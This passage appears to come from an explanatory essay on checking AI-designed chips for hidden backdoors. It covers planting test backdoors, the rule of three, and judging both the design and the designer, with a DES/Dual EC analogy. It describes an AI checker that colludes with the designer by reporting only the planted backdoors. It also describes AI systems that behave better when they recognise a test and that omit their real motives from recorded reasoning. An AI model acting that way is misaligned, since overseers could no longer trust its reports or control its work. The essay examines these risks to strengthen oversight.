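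The company can test its checkers by planting backdoors in some designs. If a checker finds all 300 planted backdoors, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, and engineers can't plant types they haven't thought of. A checker that colludes with the designer could also report only the planted backdoors, if it can tell them from the designer's own.

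An alarm from an AI checker is more useful than an all-clear. If a checker reports a backdoor, it can point to the logic and often supply an input that triggers it, and engineers can confirm both without trusting the checker. It has no comparable evidence when it reports finding nothing. A company can therefore benefit from a checker it doesn't fully trust, as long as it doesn't relax its other checks when the checker finds nothing.

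### Judging the designer as well as the design

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a similar problem when he wrote in 2025 about using AI systems to do safety research. He distinguishes between evaluating the output and evaluating the process that produced it. Output is easiest to evaluate when it has a measurable result or comes from a kind of experiment that scientists already know how to judge. Conceptual arguments are the hardest to evaluate, and human experts often disagree about them. When the output is hard to judge, people need to rely more on evidence about the AI's abilities and motives.

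By this standard, a chip's speed is among the easiest things to evaluate. The argument that a chip cannot leak a secret is much harder to evaluate, because it depends on someone having thought of every way a leak could happen. To judge that claim, a company would want to know how the developer trained the AI system, what reasoning the system recorded while designing the chip, and how it behaved when it could have cheated.

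The company could learn more about an AI system than outsiders could about the NSA, because it can give the same system thousands of test projects and compare the results, whereas cryptographers could not rerun the development of DES. But the AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, and its recorded reasoning may leave out its real motives.

Evidence about the designer can also mislead. The NSA's secrecy and its interest in reading other people's messages gave cryptographers good reason to suspect both the S-boxes and Dual EC. They were right about Dual EC, but the changes to the S-boxes had made DES stronger.
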